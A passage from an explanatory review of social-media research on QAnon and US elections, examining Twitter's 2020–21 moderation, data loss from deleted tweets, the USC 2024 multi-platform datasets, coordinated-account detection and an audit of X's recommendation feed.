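The perfect score is less impressive because the terms are so broad, including #obamagate, "deepstate", #plandemic and #savethechildren as well as #qanon. A Trump supporter who had never heard of Q but wrote #obamagate once would qualify, unless the person checking noticed the difference. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that future work should separate conspiratorial accounts from other far-right ones. Because they kept only right-leaning accounts, the group is not further evidence that QAnon was a right-wing movement.

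These accounts made up 0.7% of all accounts in the data but posted roughly 300,000 to 360,000 tweets a day, more than a tenth of the collection.

Of all 10.4 million accounts, 85.43% had no observed interaction with the QAnon accounts, meaning that neither side had retweeted, quoted or replied to the other. Among the 1.2 million most active accounts, only 34.42% had none, but active accounts interact with a lot of people. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the QAnon accounts with random groups of active accounts of the same size, only 22.19% of active accounts had no interaction with the random group. QAnon accounts therefore had contact with fewer active users than an average group of that size.

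The partisan gap also depended on the kind of contact. Among active accounts, about 72% of right-leaning ones had retweeted or quoted a QAnon account at least once, compared with 18% of left-leaning ones. But replies to and from QAnon accounts involved both sides in similar proportions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that QAnon supporters were trying to "red-pill" liberals, or convert them with shocking revelations, and they quote a tweet in which one supporter describes doing so. Some surely were, but people also reply to argue, and a single tweet can't show which motive was more common.

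### Twitter's restrictions of July 2020

On 21 July 2020 Twitter announced a crackdown on QAnon. It removed more than 7,000 accounts and kept QAnon terms out of trending topics and search, which limited about 150,000 others. To estimate the effect, Sharma and colleagues took the 10,000 hashtags that the QAnon accounts used most and fitted this equation to each:

y = mx + b + β·1{x > x₀}

- y is how often the QAnon accounts used the hashtag on a given day, relative to their total number of tweets that day.
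- x is the day.
- m is the slope, or how much use of the hashtag was already rising or falling each day.
- b is the intercept, the level at which the line starts.
- x₀ is the cut-off, which the researchers set at the end of the week of Twitter's announcement.
- 1{x > x₀} equals 0 up to the cut-off and 1 after it.
- β is the size of the jump at the cut-off.

Use of #wwg1wga was already declining (m = −0.047), and at the cut-off it dropped by as much as it would otherwise have fallen in 32 days (β = −1.512). Use of #qanon and #qarmy also dropped.

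The accounts' average output rose 22%, from 295,267 tweets a day before the restrictions to 361,176 afterwards. Each tweet received 12.5% fewer retweets, but total retweets still rose by 7% because the accounts tweeted more. Accounts created after the restrictions produced less than 3% of the volume, so new accounts do not explain the increase.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that QAnon supporters adapted by switching to other hashtags, such as #walkawayfromdemocrats and #nomailinvoting. They call their method a regression discontinuity design, which usually compares observations just before and just after a cut-off, when little else should have changed. Here the regression line covers about 11 weeks, so anything else that made a hashtag more popular in August could look like an effect of Twitter's action.

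Unrelated events seem to account for some of the changes, as Sharma and colleagues warn they could. The 20 hashtags with the largest increases include #vppick, and Biden chose his running mate in August. They also include #hermancain, the name of a Trump ally who died on 30 July. Both party conventions took place in the second half of August, and the model does not control for them.

Another problem is that if 10,000 hashtags are tested at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 500 would appear to change even if the restrictions had no effect. The published lists use a looser threshold of 20%, and eight of the 20 rising hashtags fail the 5% test.

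The drop in QAnon's own hashtags is much harder to dismiss, because Twitter had targeted those terms and the change was so large. The fall in #wwg1wga alone was bigger than the combined increase in all 20 rising hashtags. That also counts against the idea that supporters simply swapped one set of hashtags for another.

The 22% rise is weaker evidence because it is only a before-and-after comparison. Other political accounts may also have tweeted more as the election approached, and the analysis does not compare the QAnon accounts with them. Retweets per tweet may have fallen because the restrictions made QAnon less visible, or because followers saw more tweets and passed on a smaller share of them. The evidence firmly supports only the conclusion that the restrictions suppressed QAnon's labels but did not stop the people who used them from tweeting.

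QAnon was still on Twitter in the autumn. The European monitoring project Get The Trolls Out found about half a million QAnon tweets from nearly 250,000 users between 1 October and 5 November. It used a much longer list of search terms, so its count can't show whether the movement had grown or shrunk since the summer.

### The removals of January 2021

Twitter went much further after Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two days later it suspended Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts, according to *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025).

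The New Statesman analysed accounts promoting the claim that Democrats had stolen the election and found that a QAnon-linked group made up 71% of those suspended. But 99 of the 100 most influential promoters belonged to a more mainstream group, which also contained 50 of the 53 elected Republicans among the top 10,000.

Even so, the removals seem to have reduced misinformation on Twitter. Buntain and Snegovaya cite research by McCabe and colleagues that found people who had followed the suspended accounts shared less misinformation afterwards. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of vaccine misinformation, found a sharp drop in content from the community of right-wing leaders that had included Trump, although the drop later partly reversed. *Global Misinformation Spillovers in the Vaccination Debate* concludes that the suspensions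 curbed vaccine misinformation more than Twitter's COVID-19 policies did.

The effect on the users who remained is less clear. Buntain and Snegovaya tracked 1,778 accounts belonging to people who had answered a survey around the election. The news these users shared became more politically extreme straight after the removals, then moved back towards the centre over the following year. A matched group on Reddit did not show the same pattern, which suggests the cause was specific to Twitter. But conservatives were less likely to remain active, and Buntain and Snegovaya could not tell whether they had left Twitter, deleted their accounts or stopped posting.

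## The group's later election datasets

The suspensions of January 2021 also left gaps in the research record, because anyone who fetched the 2020 tweets from their IDs after that month missed everything the suspended accounts had posted.

### What is left of the 2020 collection

Outside researchers still use the tweet IDs. *Analyzing voter behavior on social media* used about 160 million tweets by 29 million users from the two months before the vote. More recently, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) started with all of the roughly 1.6 billion IDs and ended up with 542,994,806 retweets and quote tweets for *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*.

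That is about a third of the collection, but Li and colleagues left out replies and original posts, so the fraction doesn't measure how much of the collection survived. Retweets made up 69% of the tweets collected in September and October 2020. If that share held for the full collection, it contained about 1.1 billion retweets, and Li and colleagues obtained a little under half of them. Part of the shortfall arises because their study period ended in February 2021, four months before the collection did.

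The collection reached 1.6 billion IDs only in 2021, so the researchers probably fetched most of the tweets after the suspensions, which may have skewed their sample to the left. They labelled users by the news outlets those users retweeted, and 60% of their monthly user records were left-leaning and 28% right-leaning. A ratio of about 2.9 left-leaning users to every right-leaning one best separated the states Biden won from those Trump won. Twitter's Democratic-leaning public explains some of this imbalance, but the missing accounts may explain some too. Comparisons between states were more reliable, as the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning users correlated with Biden's margin over Trump at 0.84.

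Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, measured how unevenly tweets disappear. In May 2023, Küpfer tried to retrieve samples of tweets from 16 datasets that political scientists had published. On average, 78% of the tweets in ordinary datasets were still available, but only 36% of those in datasets about disinformation, hate speech, violence or bots.

Küpfer also tried to repeat Kim's study of violent tweets from the 2020 election, using the 215,923 tweet IDs Kim had shared. By November 2022, only 16.5% of the tweets could still be retrieved. Twitter's account suspensions had removed an estimated 53% of the dataset, and the other missing tweets were unavailable because users had deleted them, closed their accounts or made their accounts private.

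The surviving tweets did not show the surge of violent tweets around the Capitol riot that appeared in the original data, and mentions of Mike Pence, the vice-president, fell almost to zero. Kim had found that women in politics attracted more violent mentions than comparable men, but this effect was also missing from the surviving tweets.

If a team hydrated the USC study's tweet IDs today and found fewer bots, it also could not tell whether the first team had overcounted or Twitter had since removed some of the bots.

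Hydration has also become expensive. Twitter suspended its free academic API in June 2023, and Küpfer says the replacement costs $5,000 a month. Paid access does not recover deleted tweets. Twitter also cut the number of full tweets that researchers could share from 50,000 a day to 500. At that rate, sharing the 240 million tweets in the first release would take more than 1,300 years.

In practice, only researchers who saved the full tweets at the time can properly recheck the 2020 results. The USC team could have reduced this problem by publishing a bot score for each account number, so that others could test different cut-offs without fetching tweets. Kim's archive included word counts as well as IDs, and the word counts helped Küpfer detect the changes.

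### The 2024 X dataset

For the 2024 election, Ferrara and his USC colleague Luca Luceri led a project that collected data from several platforms. *A Public Dataset Tracking Social Media Discourse* (Balasubramanian, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's first release of X data, which contains 22 million posts from 1 May to 31 July 2024.

The team wrote a scraper that opened X in a web browser, logged in through several personal accounts and searched for election keywords one short period at a time. Each account could collect about 2,300 posts an hour. At that rate, the first release would have taken one account at least 400 days of continuous work, or about four accounts running non-stop for three months. To match the three million tweets a day of the 2020 collection, the team would have needed about 54 accounts.

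A later version runs to 30 November. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which uses it to simulate X's ranking system, reports 40.3 million posts by 4.3 million authors, or about 190,000 posts a day. Replies make up 66% of them, original posts 23% and quote tweets 11%. These shares add up to 100%, leaving none for plain retweets. The scraper could search for retweets separately, so either it found few or the researchers removed them. Without retweets, this version can't be used to group users by whom they retweet, as Sharma and colleagues did with the 2020 data.

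Balasubramanian and colleagues write that manual monitoring showed the scraper captured nearly all publicly available posts, but they give no figures and acknowledge that X's interface may not return every matching post. Even without retweets, the 2020 collection gathered roughly 930,000 tweets a day, about five times as many as the 2024 collection. X may have lost users, and the two collections used different keywords, but a gap that large makes near-complete coverage hard to believe.

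The keywords also favour Biden, because the list includes "Biden" on its own but "Trump" only in longer terms such as "Donald Trump" and "Trump2024". A post saying "Biden lost the debate" would be in the data, but one saying "Trump won the debate" might not. "Biden" appears 11.1 million times in the first release and "Trump" 5.7 million times, but these counts are not a reliable measure of public interest.

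Other terms on the list, such as "conservative" and "Third Party", probably brought in unrelated posts. Aiyappa, DeVerna and colleagues describe this problem in *A Multi-Platform Collection of Social Media Posts*, on Indiana University's dataset for the 2022 midterms. On some days, irrelevant posts, including votes for music awards, made up more than half of the raw data. After filtering these out, they read a sample of the remaining tweets and found that 89% were relevant. Balasubramanian and colleagues give no comparable figure.

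Scraping is also harder to repeat than streaming was. Because streaming captured tweets immediately, the 2020 team kept many that Twitter later removed. Scraping finds only posts that are still online when the search runs, and the results depend on X's search engine, so two teams could scrape posts from the same day and get different sets.

The 2024 data may still be easier for others to reanalyse. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* uses the posts' text and view counts, which suggests that the release contains more than IDs. The view counts are an improvement, because the 2020 study had no measure of how many people saw a tweet. The median post had 17 views. In a sample of 18,884 original posts that linked to rated news sites, posts linking to low-credibility sites averaged a third as many views as those linking to mainstream outlets.

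### TikTok and Telegram

The TikTok dataset is multimodal, combining video, speech and text. In *Tracking the 2024 US Presidential Election Chatter on TikTok*, Pinto, Bickham and colleagues (2024) used keywords and hashtags to collect 3,144,836 videos through TikTok's Research API. A total of 693,826 users published these videos between 1 November 2023 and 16 October 2024. TikTok supplied transcripts for only 15% of the videos, so the team produced more with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software.

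Transcripts let researchers study what people said on camera, which hashtags often do not reveal. Republican hashtags outnumbered Democratic ones by 1.88 million to 525,000, for example, but people who attack Trump also tag him.

TikTok does not allow the team to share the videos, so the release consists of video IDs and transcripts. The footage therefore has the same hydration problem as the 2020 tweets. The team may also lose its original copies because, according to Küpfer, TikTok wanted researchers to refresh their data at least every 15 days and delete anything no longer on the platform.

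The team's dataset from Telegram, a messaging service with little moderation, contains the messages themselves. *Unearthing a Billion Telegram Posts about the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (Blas, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) describes a first release of more than 500 million messages, about half the number in the title, from over 30,000 channels and groups. The team collected the messages, which date from 1 November 2023 onwards, between 2 August and 31 October 2024.

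The team searched Telegram for election keywords, then followed links, mentions and forwarded messages from each chat to others. This is a good way to map how fringe communities connect, but it also collects off-topic material. In the 500 most connected chats, 14% of messages were in Russian, and the most common words in the English ones came largely from cryptocurrency promotion. "Trend" appeared 958,650 times and "trump" 226,225 times. Researchers need to filter the data heavily before drawing any conclusion about the election. They also cannot see chats that Telegram or their owners deleted before the data was collected.

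The group made a fourth dataset, on Trump's network Truth Social, which *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction* (2025) cites.

### From bots to coordination

In 2020 the team checked whether each account looked automated. In its main 2024 studies, it looked for groups of accounts that behaved too much alike to be independent. Botometer might rate 20 accounts as human if one person ran them all by hand, but posting the same links from all 20 would still leave a trace. The end of free API access probably encouraged the change too, since Botometer needed to download an account's recent tweets.

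Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, applied this idea to X posts from May to July 2024. Their method has four steps:

1. List the links each account shared, and give rare links more weight than popular ones. Two accounts that both link to an obscure website are more suspicious than two that link to CNN.
2. Compare each pair of accounts, a and b, by cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a and b are their lists of weighted links. The result is 0 if they share no links and 1 if they share the same links in the same proportions.
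3. Join similar accounts into a network.
4. Keep the accounts in the top 1% for eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts connected to many others that are themselves well connected.

The top 1% is a fixed share, like the top tenth of bot scores in 2020, so it does not measure how common coordination is. But the method reached more than 99% precision in earlier tests on already verified campaigns.

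It picked out 34 accounts in May, and the researchers added six similar ones over the next two months. The evidence they found by inspecting the accounts is persuasive. Fifteen accounts had the same sentence in their profiles, including the misspelling "clik". The network promoted six pro-Trump mock news sites, four of which had identical content. Four accounts had posted AI-generated images mocking Biden or glorifying Trump, so AI played only a small part. By 25 October, X had suspended or restricted a quarter of the network.

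Minici and colleagues conclude that the campaign gained considerable traction among other users. By 1 July more than 500 accounts had shared the sites, and posts linking to them averaged 5,600 a day. But that is about 11 posts per account per day linking to obscure websites, so many of the 500 accounts may have been part of the same operation and been missed by the strict threshold.

Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2024) extended the search to Telegram and Facebook in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, using data from May and June. They looked for accounts that shared the same links, on one platform or across several, and for accounts on the same platform that posted nearly identical text within a day of each other.

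| Platform | Accounts studied | Coordinated accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 15,537 | 233 | 1.49% |
| X | 178,379 | 764 | 0.43% |
| Facebook | 6,137 | 25 | 0.41% |

Tests within X found 19 accounts by their links and 221 by their text, so at least 524 of the 764 must have come from comparing links across platforms. Shared links across platforms are weaker evidence of a campaign, because some regular readers of a partisan website may post its stories on X while others post them on Telegram.

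Coordination can also be innocent. The 16 Facebook accounts with matching text all belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media network, and it is normal for a network's pages to repeat each other's posts. Cinus and colleagues use the term "coordinated inauthentic activity", but their method detects only coordination. A person has to judge whether the accounts are deceiving anyone.

The same caution applies to their evidence of possible Russian interference. Coordinated accounts were about 1% of Telegram accounts but posted over 2,000 links to Russian state-affiliated media, nearly half of all such links. Someone was clearly promoting those outlets, but the links cannot show whether the channels' owners worked for Russia or just agreed with it.

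QAnon had become a marginal subject among the coordinated accounts on X. The 221 accounts with matching text used the word "qanon" only five times. On Telegram, 1.66% of messages from the equivalent accounts contained a QAnon term, compared with 0.12% from other accounts.

Cinus and colleagues also ran a detector for AI-written text. Coordinated accounts used more AI-written text than other accounts on Telegram, less on Facebook, and about as much on X. Such text was uncommon overall. In tests, 87% to 97% of the posts the detector flagged were AI-written. As with bot detectors, that share would be lower for ordinary posts if AI-written text is rarer among them than in the test set.

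### What X recommended

In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara studied what users see, whereas bot scores and coordination tests describe the accounts that post. They created 120 X accounts and recorded 9.79 million tweets from the accounts' "For You" feeds between 2 October and 19 November 2024. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced mix and 30 followed nobody.

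X showed the accounts that followed nobody more tweets from right-leaning users than from left-leaning ones. Among the 20 users whose tweets X recommended most to these accounts, right-leaning users received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning users 13%. Among the top 100, the gap was smaller, at 31% to 21%. Ye and colleagues call this a default right-leaning bias. An algorithm that promoted whatever was popular would have the same effect if the most popular political accounts leaned right, so the bias does not necessarily mean that X designed the system to favour conservatives.

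For accounts that followed one side, the researchers calculated how much more often X showed them a given user than it showed that user to the balanced accounts:

amplification = ((P + 1) / (B + 1) − 1) × 100%

P is how often the user appeared per 1,000 tweets in the partisan feeds, with tweets near the top given more weight, and B is the same figure for the balanced feeds. A user with a P of 2 in left-leaning feeds and a B of 1 would have an amplification of 50%.

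Left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts both saw more of their own side and less of the other. Average amplification was slightly higher in left-leaning feeds (37%) than in right-leaning ones (30%), so the effect was not stronger for conservatives, despite the rightward tilt for new accounts. The test accounts never clicked, liked or replied, so real users' feeds could be more or less one-sided.
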